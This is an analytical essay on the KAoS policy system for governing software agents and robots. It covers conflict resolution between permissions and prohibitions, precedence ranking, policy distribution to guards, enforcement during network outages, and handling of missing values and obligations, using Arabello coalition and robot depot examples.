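In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues work through a conflict from their military coalition scenario. Arabello's headquarters forbids its members any communication with outsiders, encrypted or not. One member, an intelligence agent, can supply reports from an underwater sensor grid, and a coalition agent needs them to locate a hostile submarine. Arabello's administrators therefore add a higher-ranked permission for the intelligence agent to send coalition members messages that pass a content filter. The filter allows only reports about a particular class of enemy submarine.

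KAoS keeps the permission unchanged and replaces the prohibition with three others:

- Members other than the intelligence agent may not communicate with outsiders.
- The intelligence agent may not communicate with outsiders who do not belong to the coalition.
- The intelligence agent may not send coalition members anything that the filter rejects.

The filter acts as a fourth property here, after actor, action and destination. Both original policies control the same class of action, so the piece covering differences in action is empty, leaving three pieces.

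KPAT showed the administrator the rewritten policies for approval before KAoS distributed them. The intelligence agent's enforcer then received the permission and the two prohibitions about that agent. Every other member's enforcer received only the prohibition on those other members. An enforcer could apply its policies in any order and get the same result, because no permission still overlapped with a prohibition. However, the administrator now had to maintain three prohibitions instead of the one that headquarters had written.

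### Leaving both policies in place

The team began to move away from harmonization almost at once. In the same 2003 paper, Bradshaw and colleagues mention that a recent change had made harmonization unnecessary in many cases and improved performance. By 2004, when KAoS could not determine which policy took precedence, it offered an administrator four options, including harmonization. The others were to remove one of the policies, change a priority, or split a policy into a part that overlapped with the other policy and a part that did not. Splitting, which was still in development, would keep the overlapping part and let the administrator rank it separately.

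Uszok and colleagues explain that when someone committed a policy, the 2008 version of KAoS looked for an existing policy of equal rank with an overlapping action class and an opposed modality. If it found one, it rejected the new policy and recommended ways to resolve the conflict. If the conflicting policies had different ranks, it accepted the new one. It did not automatically rewrite policies in either case.

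Guards used rank to handle contradictory policies. For each attempted action, a guard collected the policies that applied and grouped them by rank. A single permission or prohibition in the highest group was enough to decide whether the action was allowed, because the earlier check had ensured that policies within a group did not contradict each other.

In the worked example, both the permission and the prohibition would apply to agent B's message to an outside destination. The guard would refuse the message because the prohibition is in the higher group. Only the permission would apply to B's message to an inside destination, so the guard would allow it. The outcome is the same as with harmonization for all 12 cases, and the message with mixed destinations stays permitted. If the administrator withdraws the prohibition, the whole permission takes effect again without KAoS having to restore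 anything.

The two versions differ more when the ranks are equal. In the 2003 version, the newer policy would normally have taken precedence because of its later time stamp, whereas the 2008 version rejected it. An operator trying to ban movement in an emergency would then have had to rank the ban above the existing permission. She would at least have learned that the permission existed, and a permission added carelessly could no longer override an old ban unnoticed.

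Conflicts between a duty and a prohibition are harder to settle by rank alone. Suppose the duty to radio the base outranks the ban on transmissions. Harmonization would have added an exception for those calls to the ban. In the 2008 account, permissions and prohibitions, not duties, determine whether an action may go ahead. Uszok and colleagues do not explain whether a guard would let the higher-ranked duty override the ban. An administrator could avoid the problem by adding an explicit permission for the call and ranking it above the ban.

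### What each method cost

KAoS does most of the work of harmonization when someone commits a policy. It has to compare the new policy with opposed policies of every rank, build new action classes and send the replacement policies to the enforcers. A full check of 100 policies could involve up to 4,950 pairs, but the prover needs to examine only those with opposed modalities. Checking an action is then simple, although harmonization may have created extra policies to check.

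With numeric ranks, the 2008 method needs far fewer comparisons at commitment, because only policies with the same number can cause a rejection. If 300 policies were spread evenly over ten priorities, a new one would need at most 30 comparisons. The guard has more work to do, because it has to keep its policies in order and may find several that apply to one action. This extra work seems to have taken little time. The 2004 version already sorted the applicable policies by precedence when it checked an action, and Uszok and colleagues reported that an enforcer got its answer in less than a millisecond on average.

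The team published one early timing test of the conflict algorithm, run in 2003 on a 1.2 GHz Pentium III with 640 MB of memory. It consistently took a fraction of a second to commit a policy, resolve conflicts and harmonize. Adding each new policy to the prover's database typically took about ten times as long, for reasons "not yet fully understood". Bradshaw and colleagues added a workaround that kept the policies themselves out of the database, while the Stanford developers worked on speeding up the prover.

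The following year, Jung and colleagues reported that adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds on a machine with the same processor speed and memory. They attributed large performance gains over two years to improvements in the prover, though adding information was still its slowest operation. The 340-millisecond figure comes from a passage about the prover, so it may not include the time spent searching for conflicts.

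In 2003, the KAoS developers called their tests limited and did not report how many policies they had used. They therefore had little support for saying that the first results "promise a high degree of efficiency and scalability", since the number of possible policy pairs grows with the square of the number of policies. Better evidence came from the UltraLog logistics programme, where the team reported committing and distributing changes within a few seconds with hundreds of policies.

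### Deciding which policy ranks higher

Both methods depend on a sensible ranking of policies, which for years an administrator supplied by giving each policy a numeric priority. Numbers are quick to compare, but an administrator can't tell how a priority of 7 will rank without knowing the priorities of the other policies. Uszok and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that people had difficulty choosing meaningful priorities and keeping track of how they related. This is probably harder when several organisations write policies, because each can raise its own numbers so that its rules win.

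The team was therefore adding a way to derive ranks from facts about the policies. In the depot example, suppose headquarters issued its ban on robots before the technician permitted Robot324 to enter the loading bay. The new relations would favour different sides:

| Basis for precedence | Example of a ranking | Which policy wins at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A domain administrator outranks a user | Headquarters' ban |
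| Time | Newer policies outrank older ones | The technician's permission |
| Scope of the actor | Policies for Pioneers outrank policies for robots in general | The technician's permission |
| Scope of the action | Policies on one directory outrank policies on the whole volume | The technician's permission |
| Modality | Prohibitions outrank permissions | Headquarters' ban |
| Named level | High outranks medium, and medium outranks low | Whichever has the higher level |

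Users could define their own named levels and combine them with the other relations. They could also move a policy up or down the ranked list by hand.

These relations give a reason for ranking one policy above another, which people can discuss more easily than an arbitrary number, but someone still has to choose which reason applies. Scope, for example, can favor either the narrower or the broader policy. Uszok and colleagues give one example in which policies for Pioneer robots outrank those for robots in general, and another in which a larger domain's policies outrank those of its subdomains. The narrower policy should take precedence if it is a deliberate exception, but not if the broader one is a safety limit that local staff have no authority to relax.

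Scope also can't be used to rank two policies when neither policy's class contains the other's. For example, a policy for Pioneers and a policy for robots carrying fuel both apply to a Pioneer carrying fuel, but neither is more specific. An administrator would need another criterion, such as time or modality, to rank them.

### Problems that pairwise checks miss

Policies can pass every pairwise test and still have an unwanted effect together. In an example from Jung and colleagues, one policy forbids the members of a domain to communicate with each other, and another forbids them to communicate with anyone outside it. KAoS finds no conflict because both policies have the same modality, but together they leave the members unable to communicate at all. In 2004 the team hoped that KAoS would eventually flag such combinations.

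Two duties can also be impossible to carry out together. Suppose one policy requires a robot to guard the gate at noon and another requires it to be in the depot at noon. Both have the modality "required", and neither contradicts the other in the ontology. Jung and colleagues recognised that earlier obligations or a shortage of resources could make a policy impossible to implement. They left suggestions about which constraints to relax for future versions.

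A domain's default can also conflict with a duty. If the domain forbids any action that no policy permits, an agent may have a duty to send a report but no permission to send it. The three conflict tests miss this because no policy forbids the report, so they have nothing to compare with the duty.

Other policies have no effect. A ban on Pioneers entering the depot adds nothing while a ban on all robots is in force. This redundancy is harmless until someone withdraws the broader ban and expects Pioneers to be able to enter. An ineffective permission is more likely to mislead. If a higher-ranked prohibition covers every action the permission allows, the 2008 method accepts the permission without requiring any change, and its author may believe that it works. Harmonization would have produced no replacement policies, showing the author that nothing remained of the permission.

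Several prohibitions can also together cover a permission that none of them covers alone. Suppose a permission lets a domain's members send messages to anyone, and the two communication bans from Jung and colleagues' example both outrank it. The bans together remove the whole permission, though each removes only part of it. KAoS could have found this by applying the 2003 formula repeatedly, subtracting each higher-ranked prohibition from what remained of the permission.

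Comparing policies cannot show whether the remaining permissions are enough for an agent's work, because the policies do not describe that work. Someone has to list the actions the agent needs. KAoS could test whether a particular action was permitted, so an administrator could have discovered the silenced domain if she had thought to test both a message to a fellow member and one to an outsider.

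## How policies reach the agents they govern

A policy that has passed the conflict check has no effect until the right guards have a copy. To find them, KAoS needs a record of which agents exist, which guard serves each agent and which groups each agent belongs to. Administrators organised the groups as domains.

### Domains

A domain is a group of people, agents or other entities to which an administrator can apply policies collectively. In the 2003 version described by Uszok and colleagues, a domain could match a department in an organisation, or a team with changing membership that existed for one task. The agents of one domain could run on many computers, and one computer could run agents from several domains.

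Administrators could nest domains to any depth. If a depot's robots form a domain and its loading-bay robots form a subdomain, a ban on the depot's robots also covers the loading-bay robots. An agent could belong to more than one domain at a time if policy allowed it. For example, a maintenance robot that joined a search team for an afternoon would come under both groups' rules.

In *Integration of KAoS Policy Services with Semantic Web Services*, Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues describe policies that cover either a domain's registered members or any actor that fits a description. KAoS can match an actor to a description only if it receives the facts the description depends on. If a robot drives into the loading bay and nothing reports its new position, KAoS will not treat it as one of the robots there.

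Domains also supplied the default for actions that no policy covered. The developers called a domain "tyrannical" if it forbade such actions and "laissez-faire" if it permitted them. In 2003, a guard collected the defaults of all the domains in which it was registered. If they differed, it passed the default of the highest-priority domain to its enforcers. One guard usually served a whole Java virtual machine, the environment in which Java programs run, so two agents from domains with opposite defaults could apparently share a guard. Uszok and colleagues planned to look for a more flexible method.

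### Choosing the guards

In the 2003 design, a new policy went first to a domain manager, which decided whether agents could join a domain, kept policies consistent at every level of the hierarchy and notified guards of changes. The manager stored all its state in the directory service, so one manager could serve several small domains, and several managers could share the work of a large one. A new manager should also have been able to replace one that had crashed without recovering anything from it.

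Bradshaw and colleagues divide the work differently in their paper of the same year, where the directory service itself manages the domains and notifies the guards. In the 2008 account, the Distributed Directory Service also prepares each guard's updates.

The directory service held the policies and the register of agents in one ontology, so its reasoner could find every policy that controlled an action a given agent might perform. KAoS could run this query when an agent joined a domain or when a policy changed. A trusted program could also ask about a domain's policies before applying to join, if the domain's disclosure rules allowed it.

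The 2004 version used description-logic classification to find the guards with actors that could fall within a new policy's scope, and sent the policy only to those guards. It included actors that were only possibly in scope because the ontology is often incomplete. For example, a policy might forbid robots carrying fuel from entering the depot when nobody has recorded what Robot324 is carrying. Sending the policy to Robot324's guard uses a little of the guard's memory. If KAoS withheld the policy and the robot was carrying fuel, a guard with a permissive default would let the robot in.

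A simpler method is to look up the recipients in a membership list. Imperial College London's *Policy Implementation* outlines another policy system that does this. Its policy service queries a domain service for the objects in the policy's target domain and sends authorization policies to those objects. It uses the domain of the actors to decide which agents receive obligation policies. An administrator can predict the recipients by reading the lists. KAoS could also reach agents that matched a description even if nobody had listed them, but a wrong statement in the ontology could send a policy to the wrong guards.

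If a policy goes only to the guards that control the actors it governs, it can fail to reach a guard that has to check actions at a resource. For example, a rule about who may use a printer may need a guard at the printer, but that guard controls none of the people or agents that print. In the 2008 design, guards registered for policies about particular entities, classes of entities or classes of action, so the printer's guard could register for print actions, whoever performed them.

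KAoS sometimes sent redundant policies. In the Arabello scenario, the coalition permitted anything that no policy forbade. After KAoS rewrote the headquarters' ban to exempt the intelligence agent's reports, the explicit permission for those reports had no effect, but KAoS still sent it to the agent's enforcer. Bradshaw and colleagues planned to omit such policies in the next version. This would reduce traffic, but the directory service would need to send the omitted permissions if the coalition later switched to forbidding by default.

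In the 2003 version, when a policy arrived, the guard checked whether it already had an enforcer for the type of action the policy covered. If not, the guard looked one up in a registry, loaded it and gave it the policy. The registry could be on the network, so developers could add an enforcer for a new type of action while the agents were running.

### Compiling a policy into a table

In 2008, according to Uszok and colleagues, the directory service "compiled" each policy for the guards into something like a hash table, which lets a program find an entry without searching through the others, rather than sending them the policy's OWL text. The entry for a policy listed the attributes of the controlled action and the range of values accepted for each. It also listed the broader and narrower attributes defined in the ontology and, where available, an encoded definition of the class of accepted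 values.

Compilation also had to connect the policy's terms to the application's code. Uszok and colleagues give the example of a policy about publishing weather reports, in an application whose code has only a general "publish" method with a parameter for the information to be published. The program contains no separate operation for weather reports that an enforcer could intercept. KAoS therefore replaced the abstract action with the general one and moved the difference between them into a restriction on an attribute. If the policy forbade members of Team A to publish weather reports, the result would look roughly like this:

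| Part of the policy | As the author wrote it | As the guard received it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Publish a weather report | Publish |
| Performed by | Any member of Team A | Any actor on the current list of Team A's members |
| Information published | Implied by the action | Must be of the type "weather report" |

Without the restriction in the last row, a ban on weather reports would become a ban on publishing anything.

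The slow part of the reasoning is working out how classes relate, and those relations change only when someone changes the policies, the ontology or the registered entities. KAoS could therefore do this work once per change and send the guards the results. Suppose ten robots each issue five commands a second, for a total of 180,000 checks an hour. If each check needed a third of a second of ontology reasoning, checking an hour's commands would take nearly 17 hours. With compiled policies, the directory service reasons perhaps a few times a day, when an administrator changes a rule or a robot joins a team, and each check takes the guard a few milliseconds. The guard also needs no reasoner of its own.

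A compiled entry can go out of date even if the policy does not change. If a new robot joins Team A, the list in the table is wrong. The directory service recorded the information it sent to each guard. When entities registered or deregistered, it could find the guards whose stored information was now out of date and update them.

### Reconnecting and restarting

The directory service kept a registry of each guard's interests and a history of what it had already sent. When a guard reconnected after losing contact, the service used these records to put together an update. A guard that missed three new policies and one withdrawal would need only those four changes, which matters on a slow radio link.

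Guards could also save their policies to a snapshot and load them again after a restart, without connecting to the directory service. Uszok and colleagues intended this partly for standalone sensors, which may be disconnected for most of their working lives. A snapshot includes only the updates received before it was saved, and the 2008 paper does not mention a limit on its age. A sensor restarted from a year-old snapshot would therefore enforce the policies from that time until it reconnected to the directory service.

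Information about current conditions could take another route. In *Dynamic policy enforcement in JBI information management services*, Donnelly, Madden and colleagues applied KAoS to software that distributes military information for the US Air Force. They wanted services to keep less detailed logs while the message broker, the program that passes publications to subscribers, was overloaded. Their Platform State Classifier monitored the broker's load and sent the policy decision points an event reporting whether the broker was in the state "BrokerHeavilyBurdened". The policy therefore did not need to be changed or sent out again each time the load rose or fell. This arrangement suits conditions that change by the minute, but it gives guards a second source of information that can fail.

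### Losing contact with the directory service

In 2003, Uszok and colleagues claimed that enforcement could continue if the connection to the directory service broke. At worst, they wrote, the directory service would temporarily be unable to notify enforcers of relevant changes to the ontology. I think the first claim is right under one condition, and the second understates a serious problem.

Enforcement can continue without a connection to the directory service only if decisions are made locally. In the 2003 version, the enforcer, an intermediate module or the directory service itself could decide whether an action was authorized. The developers preferred the local options, partly for speed. An application that relied on the directory service for decisions would get none while disconnected. Even a local enforcer sometimes fetched the current members of a class from the directory service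 instead of storing them, so it could not look them up while disconnected.

A guard that makes decisions locally keeps applying the rules it has, even after an administrator withdraws them, until the change reaches it. Suppose the operator discovers a gas leak at noon and withdraws Robot324's permission to enter the depot, but the robot is behind a steel building and out of radio contact until 12:40. At 12:20 the robot tries to enter, and its guard, which still has the old permission, allows it. A new ban would not have reached the guard either. The directory service's history could have shown which guards had not yet received the change, but the 2008 paper does not describe using it to warn the operator.

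A delay does less harm when the operator is granting a permission. If the operator had granted a new one at noon, the robot would have waited outside until 12:40, which is inconvenient but safe. An outage therefore matters most when people are tightening the rules, which they are likely to do during an emergency or an attack, when connections are also most likely to fail.

The standard remedy in computer security is to give a permission an expiry time and require its issuer to renew it. With a ten-minute expiry, Robot324's permission would have run out by 12:10. The drawback is that a robot with a poor connection keeps losing permissions it needs, so an administrator would want short expiry times only for dangerous actions. Neither the 2003 nor the 2008 paper describes expiry times for policies. The 2008 paper's state conditions might have served a similar purpose. A policy author could have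 made a permission apply only while the guard was in contact with the directory service, provided somebody wrote a monitor to report the connection's state.

Neither paper reports a test of how the guards behave when the directory service is disconnected. The claim that enforcement continues is based on the design, which supports it for rules that a guard already has.

### The central store as a point of failure

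If the directory service itself fails, every guard is in Robot324's position. Administrators cannot add or withdraw policies, KAoS cannot check for conflicts, and new agents cannot register. In 2003 the developers set out to keep both policy management and enforcement working through the failure of any combination of components, but local copies protect only enforcement.

The stateless domain managers keep all their state in the directory service, so they don't help if that service is lost. By 2008, an administrator could save a whole KAoS configuration as OWL, including its ontologies and policies, and load it again later. She could use it to rebuild a lost directory service, except for any changes made since the last save.

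The name "Distributed Directory Service" suggests a store that runs in several places, and Uszok and colleagues wrote in 2008 that each layer of KAoS worked in a distributed way. They did not explain how KAoS would keep the policies in force consistent across separate copies of the store. If the network split in two, an administrator on one side could permit an action that an administrator on the other side had forbidden, and neither copy could detect the conflict until the network reconnected.

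More specifically, they proposed letting guards pass policies and other updates to each other. In 2008 they described this mechanism as near completion. They designed it for mobile ad hoc networks, in which vehicles or soldiers' radios relay messages among themselves without fixed base stations, so a guard may be able to reach its neighbours but not the directory service. Idhaw, Lam and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, similarly built two prototypes that used peer-to-peer protocols to distribute policies in a future military airborne network, where connections change constantly and bandwidth is scarce.

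With guard-to-guard updates, Robot324 might have received the operator's decision from a passing robot. But each guard received only the policies relevant to it, so the passing robot's guard might have had no record of a change that concerned only Robot324. Withdrawals are also harder to pass on than new policies. If one guard has a permission and its neighbour doesn't, a record of the withdrawal is needed to show whether the neighbour deleted the permission or never received it. The 2008 paper does not describe how the mechanism would handle either case.

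An attacker might prefer to take over the directory service rather than disable it. As Bradshaw and colleagues explained, guards could be lightweight because policies were normally analysed before the guards received them. A false permission that entered the store with a high enough priority would therefore reach every relevant guard and take effect. The 2003 design restricted access to the store, and administrators could write policies about who could approve policies. Guard-to-guard updates would reduce dependence on the central store, but a single captured robot could spread false rules to its neighbours unless each guard could verify where an update came from.

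## How an attempted action is allowed or blocked

A guard that holds the right policies still has to apply them before an attempted action takes effect. Take a message from the Arabello scenario, in which the intelligence agent is about to send a coalition agent a report on an enemy submarine. Suppose the agent's guard holds two policies, both as their authors wrote them:

- The higher-ranked policy permits the intelligence agent to send coalition members reports that pass a content filter.
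- The lower-ranked policy forbids all members of Arabello's headquarters to communicate with outsiders.

The agent's program calls the platform's usual method for sending a message. The enforcer's code intercepts the call and holds the message back. The enforcer then gives the guard a description of the attempted action, consisting of the sender's identity, the type of action, and property values such as the destination and content.

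The guard checks the permission first because it ranks higher than the prohibition. The sender is the intelligence agent, the destination belongs to the coalition and the filter accepts the report, so the permission applies. The guard therefore doesn't check the prohibition, and the enforcer lets the message go. If the report had been about one of Arabello's own ships, the filter would have rejected it, the permission would not have applied, and the prohibition would have stopped the message.

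### The check in pseudocode

```
when an agent attempts an action:
    the enforcer holds the action back
    description = actor, action classes, property values
    if CHECK(description) is "permitted": let the action proceed
    otherwise: block it

CHECK(description):
    for each authorization policy, highest rank first:
        if APPLIES(policy, description):
            return "permitted" or "forbidden", as the policy states
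    return the default

APPLIES(policy, description):
    if the action is not of the type the policy controls: return no
    for each property the policy restricts (including the actor):
        if the description gives no value:
            if the policy is a permission: return no
            if it is a prohibition: go on to the next property
        if the value is outside the policy's range: return no
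    if a role-value map in the policy does not hold: return no
    return yes
```

The order of checking is that of the 2008 guard, for which Uszok and colleagues gave only a brief sketch of the full algorithm. The treatment of missing values comes from their 2003 description, when the enforcer usually ran the check on its own store of policies. They do not mention that treatment in 2008, so the later guard may have handled missing values differently.

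If the 2008 guard refused an action, it raised an exception, Java's usual signal that a call has failed, with information about the policy responsible. This information would help a developer find out why a robot won't move, but an attacker could also use it to infer the rules by attempting one action after another. The KAoS developers noted that some secure applications should therefore withhold the reason.

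The developers reported in 2008 that a check takes a few milliseconds. If each check takes 5 milliseconds, a guard that handles one action at a time can process 200 a second. That is plenty for one robot's movement commands but could slow down a busy message server. Uszok and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that several enforcers could send queries at once, so a machine with more processors could do more checks. Neither paper gives the number of policies or the hardware behind its timing. Filtering the content of a long report may also take much longer than comparing a few values.

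### What the enforcer's developer supplies

Every platform needed its own enforcers, but the 2003 design kept the platform-specific part small. A developer started from a Java class called GenericEnforcer, which already included the authorization check, isActionAuthorized, and had to write two more methods. getControlledActionClasses listed the types of action the enforcer could control, and initEnforcer installed the intercepting code, such as a message filter or a monitor of resource use.

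The developer's code also had to build a description of each action, using the ontology's names for action classes and properties. It could give a property's value as the identifier of something already on record with the directory service, as a DAML description, or as raw data from the application. A tool turned the ontology's names into Java constants, so the compiler would catch a misspelt property name. By 2008 the description was a data structure called an Action Instance Description, which developers could build in Java or supply as OWL text.

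The work needed to build an enforcer varied by platform. Bradshaw and colleagues explained that an enforcer could be fully general where the environment let it find and intercept operations by name. It would follow the "implementedBy" link from an action class in the ontology to the operation in the software. For other environments, developers had to generate enforcers beforehand from the ontology or write them entirely by hand.

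### When a value is missing

An enforcer can't always fill in every property of an action. A message might go to a relay that chooses the final recipient, or an old platform might not record whether a message is encrypted. In 2003, Uszok and colleagues had the check use the worst case for missing values. If a policy restricts one of an action's properties and the description gives no value for it, the check treats the value as inside the range of a prohibition and outside the range of a permission.

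Suppose a clerk at Arabello's headquarters sends a message through a relay, and the enforcer cannot determine who will receive it. The prohibition on communicating with outsiders restricts the destination, and an unknown destination counts as an outsider, so the enforcer blocks the message. It does so even if the recipient is a colleague and the message is legitimate.

If the intelligence agent sends its submarine report through the same relay, the permission does not apply, because it requires a destination in the coalition and an unknown destination counts as outside it. The guard then checks the prohibition, which does apply, so the enforcer blocks the report even if the relay would have delivered it to the right coalition agent.

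This approach never allows an action that the guard would have refused with the value filled in. A missing value can only make more prohibitions and fewer permissions apply. If a prohibition would have decided the case, it still applies, and no new permission takes priority over it. If the guard would have refused the action by default, no permission would have applied with the value filled in, so none applies without it.

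Refusing an action can sometimes be unsafe, though. If a robot needed to move out of the way of a truck while its enforcer had no value for its speed, a prohibition on moving fast would keep it where it was. Uszok and colleagues wrote that experience would show whether their assumptions should hold in all applications.

The developers also considered using related properties to fill gaps in an action's description. Suppose "main recipient" is a subproperty of "destination", so every main recipient of a message is also one of its destinations. If the description names the main recipient but gives no destination, the check can safely use the main recipient as a destination. The reverse inference is unsafe because a known destination might only have received a copy. The developers thought values of both narrower and broader properties might be taken into account, but said the idea needed more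 study.

An application could also leave values out on purpose. In the 2008 version, a program planning a radio transmission could send the guard a partial description and ask which settings were allowed. The guard would return the maximum power and the range of frequencies for that area, after removing anything the program had no right to know. In an authorization check, which was a separate request, the guard would have assumed the worst about the missing values.

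### When no policy applies

If the guard finds no policy that applies, the default is to forbid the action in a tyrannical domain and permit it in a laissez-faire one. In 2003, Bradshaw and colleagues called these two settings "tyranny" and "democracy".

In a laissez-faire domain, such as the coalition in the Arabello scenario, a permission restricts nothing by itself. If the intelligence agent's guard had held only the permission for filtered reports, a report that failed the filter would still have gone out, because the permission would not have applied and the default would have allowed the report. The filter had an effect only because headquarters had also forbidden communication with outsiders.

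The 2003 guard settled clashes between defaults by domain priority, without considering which domain an action concerned, so the default it chose could be wrong for some of a robot's work. Suppose a depot's domain is tyrannical with priority 3, and a search team's domain is laissez-faire with priority 5. While a depot robot is helping the search team, its guard permits anything that no policy forbids. If no policy covers opening fuel valves, the robot can open one in the depot. With the priorities reversed, the robot could do nothing for the search team without explicit permission.

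An administrator can avoid this by writing a restrictive policy of low rank instead of relying on the default. Arabello's headquarters did so within the permissive coalition by banning its members from outside communication. Bradshaw and colleagues called this ban a "restrictive default policy", but the guard enforced it as an ordinary prohibition. The ban did not affect other agents on the same guard or other kinds of action, and a permission of higher rank could still make exceptions to it.

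### Deciding what belongs to a class

Most of the check is deciding whether a particular thing belongs to a class, such as whether a recipient is a member of the coalition. If the directory service has the thing on record, the enforcer can look for its identifier in a list of the class's members. Uszok and colleagues let developers tune this lookup for stable or frequently changing membership.

Frequent changes make a stored list unreliable. Cougaar, a Java platform for logistics agents, organises agents into communities, which they can join or leave while the system runs. Suppose a policy forbids agents outside the transport community from changing delivery schedules. An agent that left the community a minute ago may still be on a guard's stored list of members. Fetching the list from the directory service each time is slower, depends on the connection, and gives the right answer only if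 someone has recorded the departure there.

For such cases, KAoS let developers add a plug-in, which Bradshaw and colleagues called a classifier and Uszok and colleagues called a semantic matcher. In both accounts, it determines whether an individual thing is in the scope of a class. For the transport policy, a developer could write a classifier that gets the community's current members from Cougaar at each check. The policy would still name the community, so nobody would have to edit it or send it out again when an agent left. But each check would have to wait for Cougaar's reply, and the decision would be only as accurate as Cougaar's records.

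Message content poses a different problem, because nobody can register a report before an agent has written it. The enforcer has to pass along either a DAML description of the new report or the raw data, and a matcher decides whether the report belongs to the class that the policy names. In the 2003 version, the check looked up matchers by property name, so one matcher could handle message content and another the destination. Every matcher offered the same two operations, one to prepare it for use, for instance by loading ontologies, and one to test whether an instance belonged to a named class.

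A matcher for submarine reports has to interpret each report. If it mistakes a report on an Arabello submarine for one on an enemy submarine, the guard will base its decision on that error, even though it applies the permission correctly.

### Enforcing in the runtime or in the agent platform

Which programs an enforcer can control depends on where it is installed. Bradshaw and colleagues considered the most powerful mechanisms to be those built into the execution environment, such as the operating system or the Java virtual machine. Such a mechanism can generally control any program running there, regardless of how the program was written.

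For access control, the team used the Java Authentication and Authorization Service, which ties a program's rights to an authenticated identity. They built on this service so that a policy could apply to one agent rather than to a whole Java class. An administrator could then let one agent write to a disk while blocking another that ran the same code.

The team's other runtime mechanism was Nomads, a Java agent system. *Strong mobility and fine-grained resource control in NOMADS*, by Suri, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes its two parts: Oasis, the environment in which agents run, and Aroma, a Java-compatible virtual machine. The same group had argued in *State Capture and Resource Control for Java* that peer-to-peer computing and software agents needed capabilities that existing Java virtual machines lacked. One was capturing the full state of a running program, which lets an agent move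 to another computer in the middle of a task and continue from the same point.

Aroma's resource limits matter more for policy. A guard could limit both how fast a Java thread used the processor, disk and network and how much it used in total. Such limits address harm that separate yes-or-no decisions can miss. Suppose a policy permits an agent to send status messages, and a bug makes it send 10,000 a second. Each message passes the check because sending it is permitted. Limiting the agent's network use to 50 kilobytes a second slows the flood, whatever the messages contain. A limit on total use would eventually stop the agent from sending more.

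In 2003 an administrator could not yet use both mechanisms on one virtual machine. The Java authorization service worked with standard virtual machines but not with Aroma, though the team expected to combine them. The team was also working with Sun Microsystems, Java's developer, to add resource controls like those in Nomads to a future commercial version of Java.

The weakness of runtime enforcement is that it works at a much lower level than the terms people use to write policies. A virtual machine handles bytes sent to a network address, and nothing at that level identifies them as a submarine report for a coalition member. An agent platform has more information because agents register with it by name and send their messages through it. An enforcer in the platform can therefore apply the Arabello policies, but it controls only agents that use the platform. On DARPA's agent grid, those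 were the agents whose developers had switched to KAoS's registration code.

An administrator could combine the two mechanisms so that each covers what the other misses. If the runtime stops agents from opening their own network connections, they have to send their messages through the platform, where an enforcer can examine senders, recipients and content. I would want this arrangement for any agent that might be malicious.

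### Enforcing at the actor or at the target

A policy's site of enforcement determines which end of an interaction needs the enforcer. If 200 agents use one printer, a single enforcer at the printer can check all their requests, including those from agents that KAoS does not govern. Enforcing the policy at the actors' end requires an enforcer for every agent, and any agent without one can print freely.

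However, the printer's enforcer may have little information about the agent making the request. A visiting agent might be entitled to print because of its role in its own organisation, but if nobody has recorded that role at the printer, the permission would not apply under the rule for missing values. The visiting agent's own guard is more likely to have that information.

The target is often the wrong place to enforce rules about secrecy. Arabello's headquarters does not control outsiders' computers, and by the time a message reaches one, the secret has already left headquarters. The Arabello-HQ policy therefore specifies enforcement at the actor's site. Administrators can also choose another entity they control, such as a gateway that all outgoing messages pass through.

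In 2004 Uszok and colleagues connected KAoS to Globus, a widely used toolkit for sharing computing resources between organisations. A client requested permission from KAoS before using a service. If the guard allowed the action, KAoS gave the client a signed certificate that listed the permissions the client needed and expired after a set time. The client then presented the certificate to the service, which checked it with Globus's security mechanism.

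The client received only the rights that were both listed in the certificate and among those the service's owner had allowed KAoS to grant. For example, if the owner had allowed KAoS to grant only the right to read files, and KAoS issued a certificate for reading and deleting them, the client could only read them.

KAoS could not revoke a certificate, so after an administrator withdrew a permission, a client could keep using the service until its certificate expired. A service could avoid this delay by checking each request directly with KAoS, but it would then depend on KAoS being available.

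### Where interception fails

KPAT offered only actions that had an enforcer in the registry. If no developer had written an enforcer for opening fuel valves, an administrator could not use KPAT to forbid robots to open them, but she would discover this before relying on the ban.

The registry check has several gaps:

- It shows that an enforcer exists for a type of action, but not that the enforcer works on every platform where agents perform that action. A policy for all robots might have an enforcer for one make and none for another.
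- It does not show whether the enforcer can supply the properties that a policy restricts. If an enforcer cannot tell whether messages are encrypted, and encryption is a property in the ontology, a ban on unencrypted messages will block encrypted ones too. A permission limited to encrypted messages will never apply.
- The developers describe it as a restriction on KPAT's menus. Trusted programs could also create policies directly, and the 2003 papers do not mention a similar check for them.

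The registry also doesn't show how many other ways an agent could achieve the same result. An enforcer may intercept every call to the platform's message method while an agent opens its own network connection or writes the secret to a file that an outsider can read. Nothing describes these actions to the guard as communication, so the guard does not apply the ban on communication. The developers could close the routes they thought of, but an attacker could still use any route they missed.

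Even a well-placed enforcer can describe an action wrongly. Uszok and colleagues made the developer responsible for understanding the ontology's definition of each action that her enforcer controls. The generated Java constants prevent spelling mistakes but do not stop her choosing the wrong term. Suppose her enforcer labels every message simply as communication, although the Arabello-HQ policy controls the narrower class of unencrypted communication. The guard would have no information that places the message in the narrower class, so it would probably let an unencrypted message through. The rule for missing values would not prevent this, because it applies to property values and not to the type of action.

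The information in a description may also come from the agent itself. If an agent labels its own reports and the enforcer copies the label, a malicious agent can label a report about Arabello's navy as one about an enemy submarine. A matcher that examines the report's contents is harder to fool than one that reads the label. The pseudocode accepts whatever values it receives, so whoever writes an enforcer has to decide which sources to trust.

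KAoS can neither intercept nor describe the actions of agents outside the governed platform. On the DARPA grid, it typically restricted their dealings with governed agents, whose enforcers could block cooperation. This protected the governed agents and the resources accessed through them, but it did not control what outside agents did to each other or stop an outside robot from driving into the depot without asking permission.

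## Obligations and the automatic adjustment of autonomy

A guard can keep a robot out of the depot because the robot must first issue a movement command, which the enforcer can block. This method doesn't work for an obligation such as reporting every five minutes, because when an agent stays silent, the enforcer receives no call and the guard has no action to check. A timer would show when the agent broke the rule, but blocking its other actions would not produce a report.

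The developers gave the example of the five-minute report in 2003 and proposed that the system could respond to a missed report by diagnosing and fixing the problem, reducing the agent's permissions, or publishing a record of the noncompliance. Diagnosis suits an agent that has crashed or lost its connection. Reducing permissions limits the harm a faulty or hostile agent can do next, but an agent that loses permission to send messages cannot make its next report either. A published record helps only if others consult it before dealing with the agent.

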